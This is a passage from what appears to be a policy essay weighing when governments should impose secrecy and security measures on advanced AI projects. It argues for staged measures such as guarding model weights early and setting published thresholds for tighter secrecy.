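| Locks down permanently | +12 | −16 | −2 |
| Waits, and locks down only if progress is fast | +5.3 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Locks down now, and reopens if progress is slow | +12 | −4 | +4 |

Locking down now is better than waiting only if reopening later would leave no more than about 40% of the harm in place. How much would remain is a guess, but there are reasons to be pessimistic. The officials who decide whether to release secrets often have jobs that depend on keeping them. Researchers who left because of the restrictions may not come back. And a rival that has suspected a hidden programme will not stop worrying as soon as a government publishes some old test scores. Ken Alibek disbelieved American statements about biological weapons for two decades, until he visited the sites.

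Theft is also hard to undo, since nobody can make a thief return a copied file. Publishing a method is just as permanent. Keeping quiet about a capability can also have lasting effects, although it looks like the easiest choice to reverse because the project can announce the capability at any time. During the silence, a rival can make decisions that a later announcement won't cancel, such as starting a crash programme.

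This favours introducing security measures in stages. Guarding the weights of the most capable models makes sense in nearly every case, because it prevents the most harmful thefts and reveals little that would alarm a rival. A government should also start early on secure buildings and vetting, as Aschenbrenner advised. It can leave classification and secrecy about capabilities until there is strong evidence that progress is fast and that openness is doing more harm than good. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI does not yet have the secrecy or the controls of the nuclear arms race, so governments still have time to choose which measures come first.

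Drexler suggests that rivals use the same period to cooperate on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. This work would be useful even if they never reached a larger agreement, and it doesn't require either side to give up its present position.

The staged approach is weakest if progress suddenly becomes very fast. In the example above, waiting is pointless once it loses more than 60% of the protection, and a government that took six months to notice an intelligence explosion could lose more than that. The government could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which measurements would trigger stricter secrecy and telling its rivals what they were. If it then tightened secrecy after crossing a published threshold, a rival would have an explanation other than a planned attack, though it would also learn that progress had become fast.
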